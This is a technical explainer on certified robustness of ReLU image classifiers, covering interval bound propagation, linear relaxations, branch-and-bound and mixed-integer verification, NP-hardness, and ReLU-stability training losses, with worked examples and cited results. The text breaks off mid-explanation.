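# Training neural networks whose robustness can be proved: ReLU stability, bound-based training and the cost in accuracy

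## What it means to prove a network robust, and how the proof is computed

A neural network that classifies images takes in pixel values, computes a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Someone who knows the network can often make it misclassify an image it had classified correctly, using a change too small for a person to notice. The changed image is called an adversarial example. Researchers have proposed many defences and usually test them by attacking them, but Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) note in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that defences that seemed successful when published have often failed against a new class of attacks.

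Verification uses a proof instead of a test. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no change to a given image, within stated limits, alters a given network's prediction. This tends to take far too long for networks trained in the usual way, even small ones. Researchers have therefore started to change the training as well. They either push neurons into a range where the neurons behave linearly, which shortens the proof, or include a proven bound on the worst case in the training loss. These changes reduce accuracy on ordinary images.

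### The perturbation set and the margin

A proof needs an exact statement of what counts as a small change. Work on certified training almost always uses a box: each input value may move up or down by at most ε, the perturbation radius, independently of all the others. For an input x the perturbation set is

{ x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i },

cut off where a pixel would leave its valid range. For images, authors usually write ε as a fraction of 255, because a pixel value has 256 levels, so ε = 2/255 allows two levels in either direction. That sounds like very little. But a picture from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 input values, and with five permitted levels for each of them the box holds 5³⁰⁷² pictures. Nobody can try them all.

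The box is a conventional choice that covers faint noise but not, for example, a picture turned by a few degrees, so a proof for the box gives no guarantee about rotation. Tjeng and colleagues say that finding a set that better matches what people perceive as similar is an open research direction.

The margin for a wrong class is the score of the correct class minus the score of that wrong class. A network is robust at x if every margin stays positive everywhere in the box, so the question comes down to the sign of a minimum:

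min (score of the correct class at x′ − score of class i at x′), over all x′ in the box and all wrong classes i.

If the minimum is negative, the point where it occurs is an adversarial example, and if it is positive, none exists. A proof of robustness therefore needs only a positive lower bound on the minimum, not its exact value. Most of what follows is about computing such bounds.

Attacks give upper bounds on the same minimum. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a random point in the box, takes repeated steps in the direction that raises the network's loss, and moves the point back into the box whenever it leaves. If PGD finds a point with a negative margin, the network is not robust in that box, but PGD can miss such a point even when one exists. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and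 colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a handwritten "eight". With 200 steps and ten random restarts at ε = 0.1, PGD found only images that the network still classified as an eight, but an exhaustive search of the same box found one that it classified as a two.

### Three accuracies and the one they enclose

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that it still classifies correctly under a given attack. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier proves, within its time limit, that the network classifies the input correctly under every allowed perturbation. Early papers, such as *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018), call this "provable adversarial accuracy".

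The quantity of real interest is true robust accuracy, the share of inputs for which no adversarial example exists in the box. An attack can miss adversarial examples but cannot invent them, so empirical robust accuracy is never too low. A sound verifier can fail on a robust input but cannot certify a fragile one, so certified accuracy is never too high. Hence

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

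Tjeng and colleagues were the first to measure the middle term exactly on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They tested four versions of a small convolutional network, each trained against a different radius, and found either a proof of robustness or a counterexample for every test image. The table converts their error rates to accuracies. The earlier certificates came from a faster, looser method, and the networks had been trained explicitly to minimise that method's bound.

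| ε | Clean | Certified by the earlier method | True robust | Not broken by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.11% | 94.18% | 95.62% | 95.89% |
| 0.2 | 95.77% | 82.50% | 89.32% | 90.46% |
| 0.3 | 88.60% | 64.97% | 74.21% | 77.30% |
| 0.4 | 73.87% | 37.51% | 51.02% | 60.78% |

Both estimates are close at the smallest radius. At ε = 0.4, the attack overestimates robust accuracy by almost ten percentage points, and the earlier certificate underestimates it by more than thirteen.

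For most networks the true robust accuracy is unknown, and we have only a lower bound from the verifier and an upper bound from the attack. The gap between them depends heavily on how the network was trained. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, trained the same architecture on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 in several ways. With MTL-IBP, a method that mixes an attack with a proven bound, the verifier certified 64.41% of test images and the attack failed on 67.69%, so the true figure lies within a range of about three points. The network they trained on PGD examples alone withstood the attack on 72.41% of images, but they put its certified accuracy at approximately zero because the verifier proved none of the first ten images robust within 1,000 seconds each. This does not show that the network is fragile, because certified accuracy can be low either when adversarial examples exist or when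 proofs do not finish.

### Stable and unstable ReLUs

The ReLU makes the proof slow. A typical layer computes the affine function z = Wh + b, where h is the previous layer's output, W is a weight matrix and b is a bias vector, and then applies ReLU(z) = max(z, 0) to each entry of z. Each entry is called the pre-activation of its ReLU. The ReLU returns a positive pre-activation unchanged and returns zero for a negative one. Both pieces are linear, so the only difficulty is the switch between them.

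Over a small box many ReLUs never switch. Suppose that l ≤ z ≤ u holds for every perturbed input. There are three possibilities:

- l ≥ 0: the ReLU is stable and active, and one can replace it with the identity.
- u ≤ 0: the ReLU is stable and inactive, and one can replace it with zero.
- l < 0 < u: the ReLU is unstable, as far as these bounds can tell.

If every ReLU is stable, the margin on the box is a single affine function a·x′ + c, and its minimum is the value at the centre minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of a.

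A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show the rest. Let its margin be

m(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.5,

and take the input (1, 0), where m = 1.5. At ε = 0.4, x₁ lies between 0.6 and 1.4 and x₂ between −0.4 and 0.4, so both pre-activations lie between 0.2 and 1.8. Both ReLUs are stable and active. The x₂ terms cancel, the margin equals 2x₁ − 0.5 everywhere in the box, and its minimum is 0.7. The network is robust there, and the proof took one line.

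### Interval arithmetic

In a deep network somebody has to supply l and u for every neuron. The cheapest way is interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper limit through the network layer by layer. When it serves to bound a network's output, researchers call it interval bound propagation (IBP). Gowal and colleagues write the rule for an affine layer in terms of the centre μ = (u + l)/2 and the radius r = (u − l)/2 of the incoming intervals:

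new centre = Wμ + b,  new radius = |W|r,

where |W| is W with every entry made positive. The new limits are the centre minus and plus the radius. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so its rule is simpler still: apply the ReLU to the lower limit and to the upper limit. The whole computation costs about as much as two ordinary passes through the network, which is why it is cheap enough to repeat at every training step, as later methods do.

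In the example at ε = 0.4, the inputs have centre (1, 0) and radius (0.4, 0.4). Both hidden neurons get centre 1 and radius 0.8, so their limits are 0.2 and 1.8, which the ReLUs leave unchanged. The output gets centre 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5 and radius 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. The lower bound on the margin is therefore −0.1, which is too low to prove robustness, although the true minimum is 0.7.

The interval bound is loose because it ignores which inputs produce each neuron's limits. The first neuron reaches 0.2 only when x₂ = −0.4, and the second only when x₂ = +0.4. No single input does both, but the output interval still includes that case. The interval bound is 1.5 − 4ε as long as both ReLUs are stable, so it certifies radii up to 0.375, although the network is robust up to 0.75. Tjeng and colleagues found a similar gap on small MNIST networks. They compared several fast verifiers, most of them tighter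 than intervals, with the exact answer, and the best certified radius was less than half the true one.

Interval bounds are still sound. They can misclassify a stable ReLU as unstable, which makes a proof harder than necessary, but they never misclassify an unstable ReLU as stable. In the first layer, the bounds are exact because the inputs vary independently.

Now widen the box to ε = 0.7. Both pre-activations range from −0.4 to 2.4, so both ReLUs are unstable. The interval after each ReLU runs from 0 to 2.4, and the lower bound on the margin drops to −0.5. To find the true minimum one can go through the sign patterns:

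- Both pre-activations at least zero: the margin is 2x₁ − 0.5, and since x₁ ≥ 0.3 its minimum is 0.1.
- Only x₁ + x₂ positive: the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 0.5. Here x₂ is larger than x₁, so the margin is above 2x₁ − 0.5 and again above 0.1.
- Only x₁ − x₂ positive: the same by symmetry.
- Both negative: adding the two conditions gives x₁ < 0, and the box contains no such point.

The minimum is 0.1 and the network is still robust. But two unstable ReLUs already made four cases, and a hundred would make 2¹⁰⁰.

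### Linear relaxation

Between one crude interval and a full list of cases lies the idea of replacing an unstable ReLU by straight lines that enclose it. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, uses three of them. For a pre-activation z between l < 0 and u > 0, the output h has to satisfy

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

In the plane of z and h, these constraints enclose a triangle. Its two lower edges are the ReLU, and its upper edge joins the ReLU's values at l and u. This triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU between those limits. All three constraints are linear, so minimising the margin subject to them is a linear program, which standard software can solve in polynomial time. The relaxed problem allows all the real network's behaviour and some more, so its minimum is a valid lower bound on the network's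 true minimum margin.

In the example at ε = 0.7, the triangle relaxation gives a minimum margin of exactly 0.1 without splitting into cases. Both hidden neurons have positive output weights, so minimising the margin pushes h down onto the triangles' lower edges, where the relaxation is exact.

Reversing those weights gives the margin 3.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which is also 1.5 at (1, 0) and whose true minimum at ε = 0.7 is also 0.1. Minimising it now pushes h up to the triangle's upper edge. At (1.7, 0) each ReLU returns 1.7, but the triangle allows 1.8, so the lower bound is −0.1. This is much tighter than the interval bound of −1.3, but it still doesn't prove that the margin stays positive.

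Solving a linear program for every image is slow on a large network. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) builds on a faster method, CROWN, which keeps the upper edge but uses only one lower line, h ≥ αz, with a slope α between 0 and 1. CROWN then carries one linear expression backwards from the output to the input. This suits graphics processors and can be several orders of magnitude faster than solving the linear program. In the first version of the example, α = 1 for both neurons gives the exact value, 0.1, while α = 0 gives −0.5, which is no better than intervals. Later versions of CROWN tune the slopes by gradient ascent.

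Tuning the relaxation can tighten the bound only so far. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bound that relaxing each neuron separately can give, on MNIST and CIFAR networks trained both normally and robustly. That bound did little to close the gap between what PGD could break and what faster relaxations could prove robust. Methods of this kind are called incomplete verifiers because, although their bounds are sound, a negative bound doesn't settle whether the network is robust.

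### Branch and bound

A complete verifier, given enough time, either proves robustness or finds a counterexample. Most current ones get there by combining relaxation with case distinctions. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, showed that several earlier verifiers, which their inventors had described in quite different terms, were all instances of one scheme:

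1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole box with an incomplete method. If it is positive, the proof is finished. An attack runs alongside, and if it finds a negative margin the network is not robust at this input.
2. Otherwise pick an unstable ReLU and split the problem into two, one with z ≥ 0 and one with z ≤ 0. In each of them that ReLU is linear.
3. Compute a new lower bound for each sub-problem. Discard a sub-problem if its bound is positive or if no input satisfies its constraints.
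4. Split what remains on another unstable ReLU, and continue until nothing remains or a counterexample turns up.

In the reversed example the first bound is −0.1, so the procedure splits on x₁ + x₂. Where this sum is at most zero, x₂ is at most −0.3, so x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.6 and the other neuron is stable without a split. The minimum in this half is 2.1, so it needs no further splitting. Where the sum is at least zero, the relaxed bound is still −0.1, and a second split, on x₁ − x₂, gives minima of 0.1 and 2.1. The procedure checks three final cases instead of four, which is a small saving, but in a large network discarding one case early can remove an enormous number of combinations.

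Once the procedure has split every unstable ReLU, each remaining case is a linear program that can be solved exactly, so the method is complete. The number of unstable ReLUs therefore limits the depth of the search tree, as Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025) note in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*. A network with k unstable ReLUs produces at most 2ᵏ final cases.

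A verifier can also split the input box instead of a ReLU. Bunel and colleagues found that this works very well on small problems with few inputs but is often inadequate for large networks, where splitting on ReLUs gives the verifier far more options.

The bounding step takes most of the effort. Fast bound propagation in the style of CROWN cannot by itself use a condition from an earlier split, such as x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. Wang and colleagues added these conditions through Lagrange multipliers, which are adjustable penalties that keep the bound valid, and verified up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with linear programs. *Closing the Loop* (2026) still describes state-of-the-art verifiers as linear bound propagation inside branch and bound.

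### Mixed-integer encoding

Another route hands the case distinctions to general-purpose optimisation software. A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables may take only whole-number values. Tjeng and colleagues give each unstable ReLU one binary variable a, which is 1 when the ReLU is active and 0 when it is inactive, and write

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u·a,  h ≤ z − l(1 − a),  a ∈ {0, 1}.

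When a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force h = z, and when a = 0, the first and third force h = 0, so the encoding is exact. If a can take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints describe the triangle again. Solvers use this relaxed problem to compute bounds while they branch on the binary variables.

A stable ReLU needs no binary variable, so the example is a plain linear program at ε = 0.4 and has two binary variables at ε = 0.7. It is therefore worth computing tight values of l and u before the main search. Tjeng and colleagues first compute these bounds with intervals, then use slower linear programs only for neurons that are still unstable. With this and other refinements, their verifier ran two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex, previously the leading complete verifier, and handled a network with more than 100,000 ReLUs.

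### Why exact proofs can take exponential time

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) states that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether any input satisfies given linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs, which amounts to searching for a counterexample. A problem is NP-complete if its proposed solutions are quick to check and a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Unless P equals NP, every exact verifier, however refined, therefore needs more than polynomial time on some networks.

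Their argument translates logical formulas into networks. Inputs stand for truth values, 1 for true and 0 for false. A clause such as "p or q or r" becomes 1 − max(0, 1 − (p + q + r)), which is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 otherwise. The last layer adds up the clauses, so the formula has a solution exactly when some input makes the sum equal to the number of clauses. Deciding whether such a formula has a solution is NP-complete.

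In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) repaired gaps in the original proof. One gap was that the part of the network meant to keep inputs close to 0 or 1 also accepted every value in between. They replaced that part with max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. They also showed that the problem stays NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. An expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), extends the hardness result to networks whose only activation is the ReLU.

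In practice, robustness is harder to confirm than an adversarial example, because a proof of robustness has to cover every case, while an adversarial example can be checked with one pass through the network. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, report that even with much faster software, difficult instances often can't be solved with a reasonable amount of computation.

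Sälzer and Lange's repair also implies that the problem is solvable in polynomial time when the number of ReLUs is bounded, because one can try every combination of active and inactive ReLUs and solve a linear program for each. Stable ReLUs do not add combinations, so Xiao and colleagues expect a network with 1,000 ReLUs, of which 100 need branching, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that all need it. For a given architecture, the number of unstable ReLUs depends on the radius (in the example, both neurons become unstable once ε exceeds 0.5) and on the weights, which training can change.

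## Why adversarially trained networks are hard to verify

Adversarial training is the best-known way to make a network robust. For each training image, it runs an attack such as PGD, then trains the network on the perturbed image the attack returns. The resulting networks often withstand strong attacks, but verifiers can rarely prove them robust.

### A lower bound on the worst case

The usual training loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the margins. If the correct class leads the wrong ones by margins m₁, m₂, and so on, the loss is

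L = log(1 + e^(−m₁) + e^(−m₂) + …),

which is close to zero when every margin is large and grows as any of them turns negative. Training for robustness aims at the largest value of this loss in the box around each image:

minimise over θ the average, over training pairs (x, y), of max { L(θ; x′, y) : x′ in the box around x }.

Here θ is the network's weights and biases, and y is the correct class. De Palma (2026) notes in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that computing the inner maximum exactly is as hard as verification, so training normally uses an approximation.

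Adversarial training takes the loss at x_adv, the point that the attack found. This point lies in the box, so

L at x_adv ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss computed from proven bounds on the margins.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes adversarial training as minimising a lower bound on the worst-case loss and certified training as minimising an upper bound. A small upper bound guarantees a small worst-case loss, whereas a loss of 0.01 at the adversarial example x_adv shows only that the worst-case loss is at least 0.01.

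PGD misses adversarial examples mostly when they lie near the edge of the box. Tjeng and colleagues grouped MNIST images by the distance to their nearest adversarial example and counted how often PGD found one from a single random start. It nearly always succeeded when the distance was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached the radius used in training. They point out that someone could exploit this to make a vulnerable network look robust under PGD, by training it so that its adversarial examples mostly lie just inside the edge.

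### What the loss leaves free

The adversarial loss depends on the network's output at one point per image. It does not directly limit the range of a hidden neuron's pre-activation over the rest of the box, which determines whether the ReLU is stable.

The two-input network from the previous section shows how much this matters. Its margin was ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.5, and at the input (1, 0) with ε = 0.4 both ReLUs were stable. Now add two hidden neurons that both compute ReLU(x₂), and give them output weights of 4 and −4. They cancel at every input, so the network's output does not change anywhere, and neither does the adversarial loss. The bounds do change:

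| | Original network | With the extra pair |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable ReLUs | 0 | 2 |
| True minimum margin | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Lower bound from intervals | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Lower bound from the triangle relaxation | 0.7 | −0.1 |

The triangle relaxation treats the two copies as separate neurons, so one can take a low value while the other takes a high one. A verifier now has to split on the sign of x₂ to recover a proof that previously took one line. Exact copies are contrived, but partial cancellations loosen the bounds in the same way, and the adversarial loss does not penalize them.

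The bounds get looser with depth. Interval arithmetic multiplies the radius by |W| at every affine layer. Suppose the absolute weights into each neuron add up to 3 and all ReLUs are active. An input radius of 0.1 then becomes 0.3 after one layer and about 219 after seven, although the true ranges may be far smaller. Mao and colleagues describe the error of interval bounds as exponential in depth. Wide intervals are also more likely to contain zero, so the verifier counts more ReLUs as unstable and has to relax each of them, which further loosens the bounds on the next layer. Linear relaxation slows this growth but does not stop it. When the final bound is too loose, the verifier has to split the problem into as many as 2^U cases for U unstable ReLUs.

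### How often the proofs fail

Xiao and colleagues measured the effect in 2018 on a small MNIST network with two convolutional layers, one fully connected layer and 4,804 ReLUs. After plain adversarial training at ε = 0.1, the network classified 99.17% of clean test images correctly and 95.04% under a 40-step PGD attack. On an average image, about 1,518 of the network's ReLUs, almost a third, were unstable, so a verifier may have to check up to 2¹⁵¹⁸ (roughly 10⁴⁵⁷) cases.

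The exact verifier of Tjeng and colleagues had an hour for each of the first 100 test images. It proved 19 robust, showed that 4 were not, and ran out of time on the other 77. Including the time to compute bounds beforehand, verification took an average of about an hour per image on eight processor cores, so the full test set of 10,000 images would have taken more than a year.

Verifiers have since become much faster, but networks have also grown. In 2026 Melis and colleagues used adversarially trained networks with seven layers as teachers for other networks. On MNIST, the teachers withstood AutoAttack, a standard combination of several strong attacks, on 98.97% of images at ε = 0.1 and 93.83% at ε = 0.3. Yet Melis and colleagues could not verify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds per image. The same was true of their teachers for CIFAR-10 and for TinyImageNet, a harder set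 of photographs in 200 classes. Mao and colleagues, who had trained most of these teachers, had run into the same problem, as the previous section mentioned for CIFAR-10.

Ten images are too few to establish the certified accuracy of approximately zero that both groups report. A verifier that could prove robustness for a quarter of all images would still fail on all ten about 6% of the time. The true certified accuracy of any single network might therefore be well above zero, though the same result on every dataset makes a high figure unlikely.

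The size of the networks does not explain the failure, because the students that Melis and colleagues trained have the same architecture as the teachers. When the training loss included a proven bound, the verifier certified 98.53% of MNIST images at ε = 0.1. This training reduced clean accuracy slightly on MNIST and much more on CIFAR-10.

A verifier can still settle most cases on some adversarially trained networks. In their 2025 work on predicting timeouts, Kaulen and colleagues ran a current verifier on a small PGD-trained residual network for CIFAR-10. Within ten minutes per image on a modern GPU, it settled 619 of 703 cases at ε = 2/255. It settled only 198 of 500 on a second PGD-trained residual network, where the radius for each image was 70% of the smallest radius at which an attack had succeeded. How hard a network is to verify therefore depends on its size and the radius as well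 as on its training.

### Adversarial training makes weights sparser

Adversarial training also has a side effect that helps verification. In a linear network one can calculate it exactly. Let the margin be w·x + b. The worst perturbation moves every input by ε against the sign of its weight, so the smallest margin in the box is

w·x + b − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …) = w·x + b − ε‖w‖₁.

The ℓ1 norm ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Training has to keep this sum low to keep the worst-case margin high. Xiao and colleagues equate this with ℓ1-regularisation, a standard technique that adds the sum to the loss. ℓ1-regularisation tends to set many weights to exactly zero, because it pushes each weight towards zero with the same strength however small the weight becomes.

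Adversarial training is not fully equivalent to adding a norm penalty. In adversarial training the norm is inside the cross-entropy, so its influence fades once the margins are large, whereas a separate penalty continues to act. This may be one reason why the side effect is too weak, although the argument covers only linear networks.

Sparse weights make verification easier. The linear programs contain fewer variables, and the intervals widen less from layer to layer because the entries of |W| are smaller. In the example above, an ℓ1 penalty would shrink the weights 4 and −4 together without changing any output.

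The evidence for deep networks is experimental. Xiao and colleagues found many sparse layers in adversarially trained networks, but the verifier proved robustness for only 19 images on one such network, even with any benefit that adversarial training brings. Adding an explicit ℓ1 penalty and removing near-zero weights raised the proved share to 89%, with only two minutes per image.

### What else makes an instance slow

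The number of unstable ReLUs explains much, but not all, of these differences. Tjeng and colleagues compared five MNIST networks at ε = 0.1. The verifier can rule out a label if bounds alone show that its score stays below that of some other class.

| Training and type of network | ReLUs | Unstable | Labels ruled out | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-relaxation bound, small convolutional | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 s |
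| Adversarial with ℓ1 penalty, same architecture | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 s |
| Linear-relaxation bound, large convolutional | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 s |
| Adversarial with ℓ1 penalty, fully connected | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 s |
| Semidefinite-relaxation bound, fully connected | 500 | 298 | 0.0 | 312 s |

The total number of ReLUs predicts verification time poorly. The network with 48,064 was almost seven times faster to verify than the one with 500. The number of unstable ReLUs is a better predictor, but the slowest network had only 298 of them, fewer than two of the faster networks had. Its bounds never ruled out a wrong class, so the solver had to check all of them. Xiao and colleagues also found images that took a long time to verify despite few unstable ReLUs, and did not determine the cause.

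Kaulen and colleagues used statistical models to predict, every ten seconds, whether a running verifier would finish in time. The models used the number of unstable ReLUs, the verifier's initial bounds, the smallest margin an attack had reached, and the state of the search tree. The most informative features were the size of the search tree and the current bounds. The initial bounds and the attack's margin mattered mainly early in a run, and the number of unstable ReLUs mattered little. This makes sense if a proof's difficulty depends on how close the true minimum margin is to zero. A loose bound is enough when the minimum is 5, but when it is 0.01 the verifier may have to split almost every unstable ReLU.

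Their result does not contradict the table, though. They usually trained one network for each benchmark, so they compared images on the same network, where the number of unstable ReLUs may vary much less than between networks. They also suggest that the count mattered little because ten minutes was too short to explore the whole tree. They consider it still unknown why some instances are harder than others.

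*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that adding a little random noise to a network's weights does not, in general, remove the hardest cases. These cases therefore do not all depend on exact coincidences between weights, like the cancelling pair above. The proof turns logical formulas into networks with one hidden layer and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ to every weight and bias. For a formula with m clauses, the network's maximum output lies at least m/60 above or below the threshold that the verifier has to check. The combined effect of the noise also grows in proportion to m, but at a lower rate, so the correct answer stays the same with probability at least 1 − e^(−m/8). An exact verifier that was fast on average over the noise, for every starting network, would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for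 all NP problems, which most computer scientists consider impossible. Soltanalian adds that the theorem concerns worst-case networks and does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

### Why a failed proof is not a sign of fragility

An image may be robust even when a verifier fails to prove it. Tjeng and colleagues measured how often this happens for the adversarially trained network with 400 ReLUs. PGD had found adversarial examples for 9.03% of test images, counting those the network already misclassified, and an earlier incomplete verifier had failed to certify 15.41%, which left 6.38% undecided. Their exact verifier then decided every image and found adversarial examples for 9.74%, so about nine in ten of the undecided images were robust.

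They also made a network easier to verify while leaving its robustness almost unchanged. In the slowest network in the table, they set the smallest 80% of the first layer's weights and the smallest 25% of the second layer's to zero, and rescaled the rest. The share of images on which the verifier ran out of time fell from 16.5% to 3.2%, and certified accuracy rose from 69.19% to 81.74%. The share of images with a known adversarial example rose slightly, from 14.36% to 15.03%, so the network had not become more robust, and most of the earlier failures were due to the difficulty of the proof.

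An undecided image may still be fragile, and in the 400-ReLU network about one in ten undecided images were. Xiao and colleagues' verifier found no adversarial example in an hour of computation for the 77 images it left undecided, but an exact search that stops early can miss one, just as an attack can.

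## A loss term that keeps ReLUs stable

Xiao and colleagues set out to improve on the baseline network for which an exact verifier had proved only 19 of 100 digits robust. Training and verification are usually separate steps, but they proposed designing them together, so that the trained network would be easier to verify. They kept adversarial training to make the network robust. To make that robustness easier to prove, they made the weight matrices sparse and penalised ReLUs that can switch inside the box.

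### Sparse weights and fewer ReLUs

They began with ℓ1-regularisation, weighted by 0.00002 on MNIST and 0.00001 on CIFAR-10, the largest values they found that did not reduce clean accuracy. The penalty leaves many weights tiny but not exactly zero, so they also set every weight smaller than 0.001 to zero.

ReLU pruning replaces ReLUs that rarely or never switch between active and inactive across the training images. Replacing a ReLU with the identity if every training image activates it, or with zero if none does, leaves the network's output on those images unchanged. The method also covers ReLUs that almost never switch. A ReLU active on fewer than 10% of training images became zero, and one inactive on fewer than 10% became the identity. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, this hardly affected accuracy with or without an attack. A replaced ReLU is linear everywhere, so a verifier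 doesn't have to branch on it. However, the replacement slightly alters the network, and a proof then holds only for the altered network.

The table shows what each measure added on MNIST at ε = 0.1. Build time is the time the verifier spends computing bounds for every neuron and setting up the mixed-integer program, and solve time is the time the solver then takes.

| Training, each row adding one measure | Clean | Certified | Unstable ReLUs | Build time | Solve time |
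|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 19.00% | 1,518 | 651 s | 2,970 s |
| + ℓ1-regularisation | 99.00% | 82.17% | 505 | 79 s | 22 s |
| + pruning of small weights | 98.99% | 89.13% | 503 | 19 s | 12 s |
| + ReLU pruning | 98.94% | 91.58% | 278 | 10 s | 6 s |

The solve times are not strictly comparable, because the verifier had an hour per image for the first row and 120 seconds for the others, and an unfinished attempt is counted at its full time limit. The difference is still real, since even the 23 images that the verifier resolved for the baseline network took about 14 minutes each on average.

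ℓ1-regularisation helped most, and it removed two thirds of the unstable ReLUs although it does not target them. Pruning small weights left the number of unstable ReLUs almost unchanged, yet it halved the solve time, cut the build time to a quarter and raised certified accuracy by seven points. Sparsity therefore helps even where it stabilises nothing. ReLU pruning then removed almost half of the remaining unstable ReLUs.

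Certified accuracy rose mostly because the verifier finished more proofs within the time limit. The share of images it left undecided fell from 13.8% with ℓ1-regularisation alone to 2.9% with all three measures. Clean accuracy fell by less than 0.25 percentage points from the first row of the table to the last.

### From a sign to a loss

None of these measures penalises instability directly. A verifier treats a ReLU as stable when the limits l and u of its pre-activation have the same sign, so the product sign(u)·sign(l) is 1 for a stable ReLU and −1 for an unstable one. Training could try to raise this product for every neuron. But the product is flat everywhere except for a jump where a limit crosses zero, so its gradient gives no direction. Xiao and colleagues replaced it with a smooth function, with the sign reversed so that lower values are better:

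F(u, l) = −tanh(1 + u·l).

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. F is therefore close to −1 for a clearly stable ReLU and close to 1 for a clearly unstable one. They called it the RS loss, for ReLU stability, and added it to the training loss for every ReLU with the same weight:

total loss = adversarial loss + λ₁ · (sum of all |weights|) + λ₂ · (sum of F(u, l) over all ReLUs).

The limits u and l belong to the box around the current training image, so the penalty depends on the image and on ε.

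The gradient shows which neurons this loss can change. Write s = 1 − tanh²(1 + u·l) for the slope of tanh at that point. Then

∂F/∂u = −l·s,  ∂F/∂l = −u·s.

The values below follow from the formula and are not measurements.

| u | l | F | Slope in u | Slope in l |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.91 | −0.09 | −0.18 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.76 | 0.42 | −0.84 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.995 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
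| 5 | −5 | 1.00 | about 10⁻²⁰ | about −10⁻²⁰ |

At u = 2 and l = −1, a step of gradient descent lowers u and raises l by twice as much. This makes sense because l is closer to zero, so the neuron can become stable soonest by turning permanently active. At u = 1 and l = 0.5, the neuron is already stable, but the loss still pushes both limits a little further from zero. The 1 inside the tanh weakens this push by moving the steepest part of the curve from u·l = 0 to u·l = −1, where the neuron is still unstable.

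At u = 5 and l = −5 the gradient is almost zero, and the 32-bit arithmetic common in training rounds it to zero. Such a neuron adds the maximum penalty, but the gradient gives no direction for reducing it. The RS loss therefore has the least effect on the most unstable neurons. Something else, such as the ℓ1 penalty, has to narrow their intervals first.

Rewriting the loss with the centre μ = (u + l)/2 and the radius r = (u − l)/2 of the interval shows another property. Since u·l = μ² − r²,

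F = −tanh(1 + μ² − r²),

and the neuron is stable when |μ| is at least r. Training can lower F by moving the centre away from zero or by narrowing the interval. For u = 2 and l = −1 the centre is 0.5 and the radius is 1.5, so the slope is three times as steep in the radius as in the centre. The RS loss therefore works largely by making neurons less sensitive to their inputs. This also makes the network less able to fit the data, which fits the warning of Xiao and colleagues that too large a weight on the loss can reduce the model's capacity.

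The loss can also fall without making verification easier. For example, suppose a neuron has u = 1 and l = −1. Dividing its incoming weights and bias by ten and multiplying its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's function unchanged. The neuron is as unstable as before, but u·l rises from −1 to −0.01 and F drops from 0 to −0.76. The ℓ1 penalty partly discourages this, because the outgoing weights have to grow. But a low RS loss still does not guarantee few unstable ReLUs, so one has to count them separately.

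### Intervals that cancel

The loss needs the bounds u and l at every training step. The verifier computes its bounds with linear programs, which are far too slow for this. The loss uses interval arithmetic instead, which needs only matrix multiplications and is easy to backpropagate through. It then penalises every unstable ReLU, but also some stable ones, because the interval bounds are too loose to show that they are stable. Penalising those stable ReLUs restricts the network for no benefit.

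To reduce these errors, Xiao and colleagues improved the interval rule. They illustrate it with a network that has one input z between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons, ReLU(z + 2) and ReLU(−z + 2), and their sum as output. Ordinary interval arithmetic puts the first neuron between 2 and 3 and the second between 1 and 2, so it puts the sum between 3 and 5. But both ReLUs are always active, so one can drop them:

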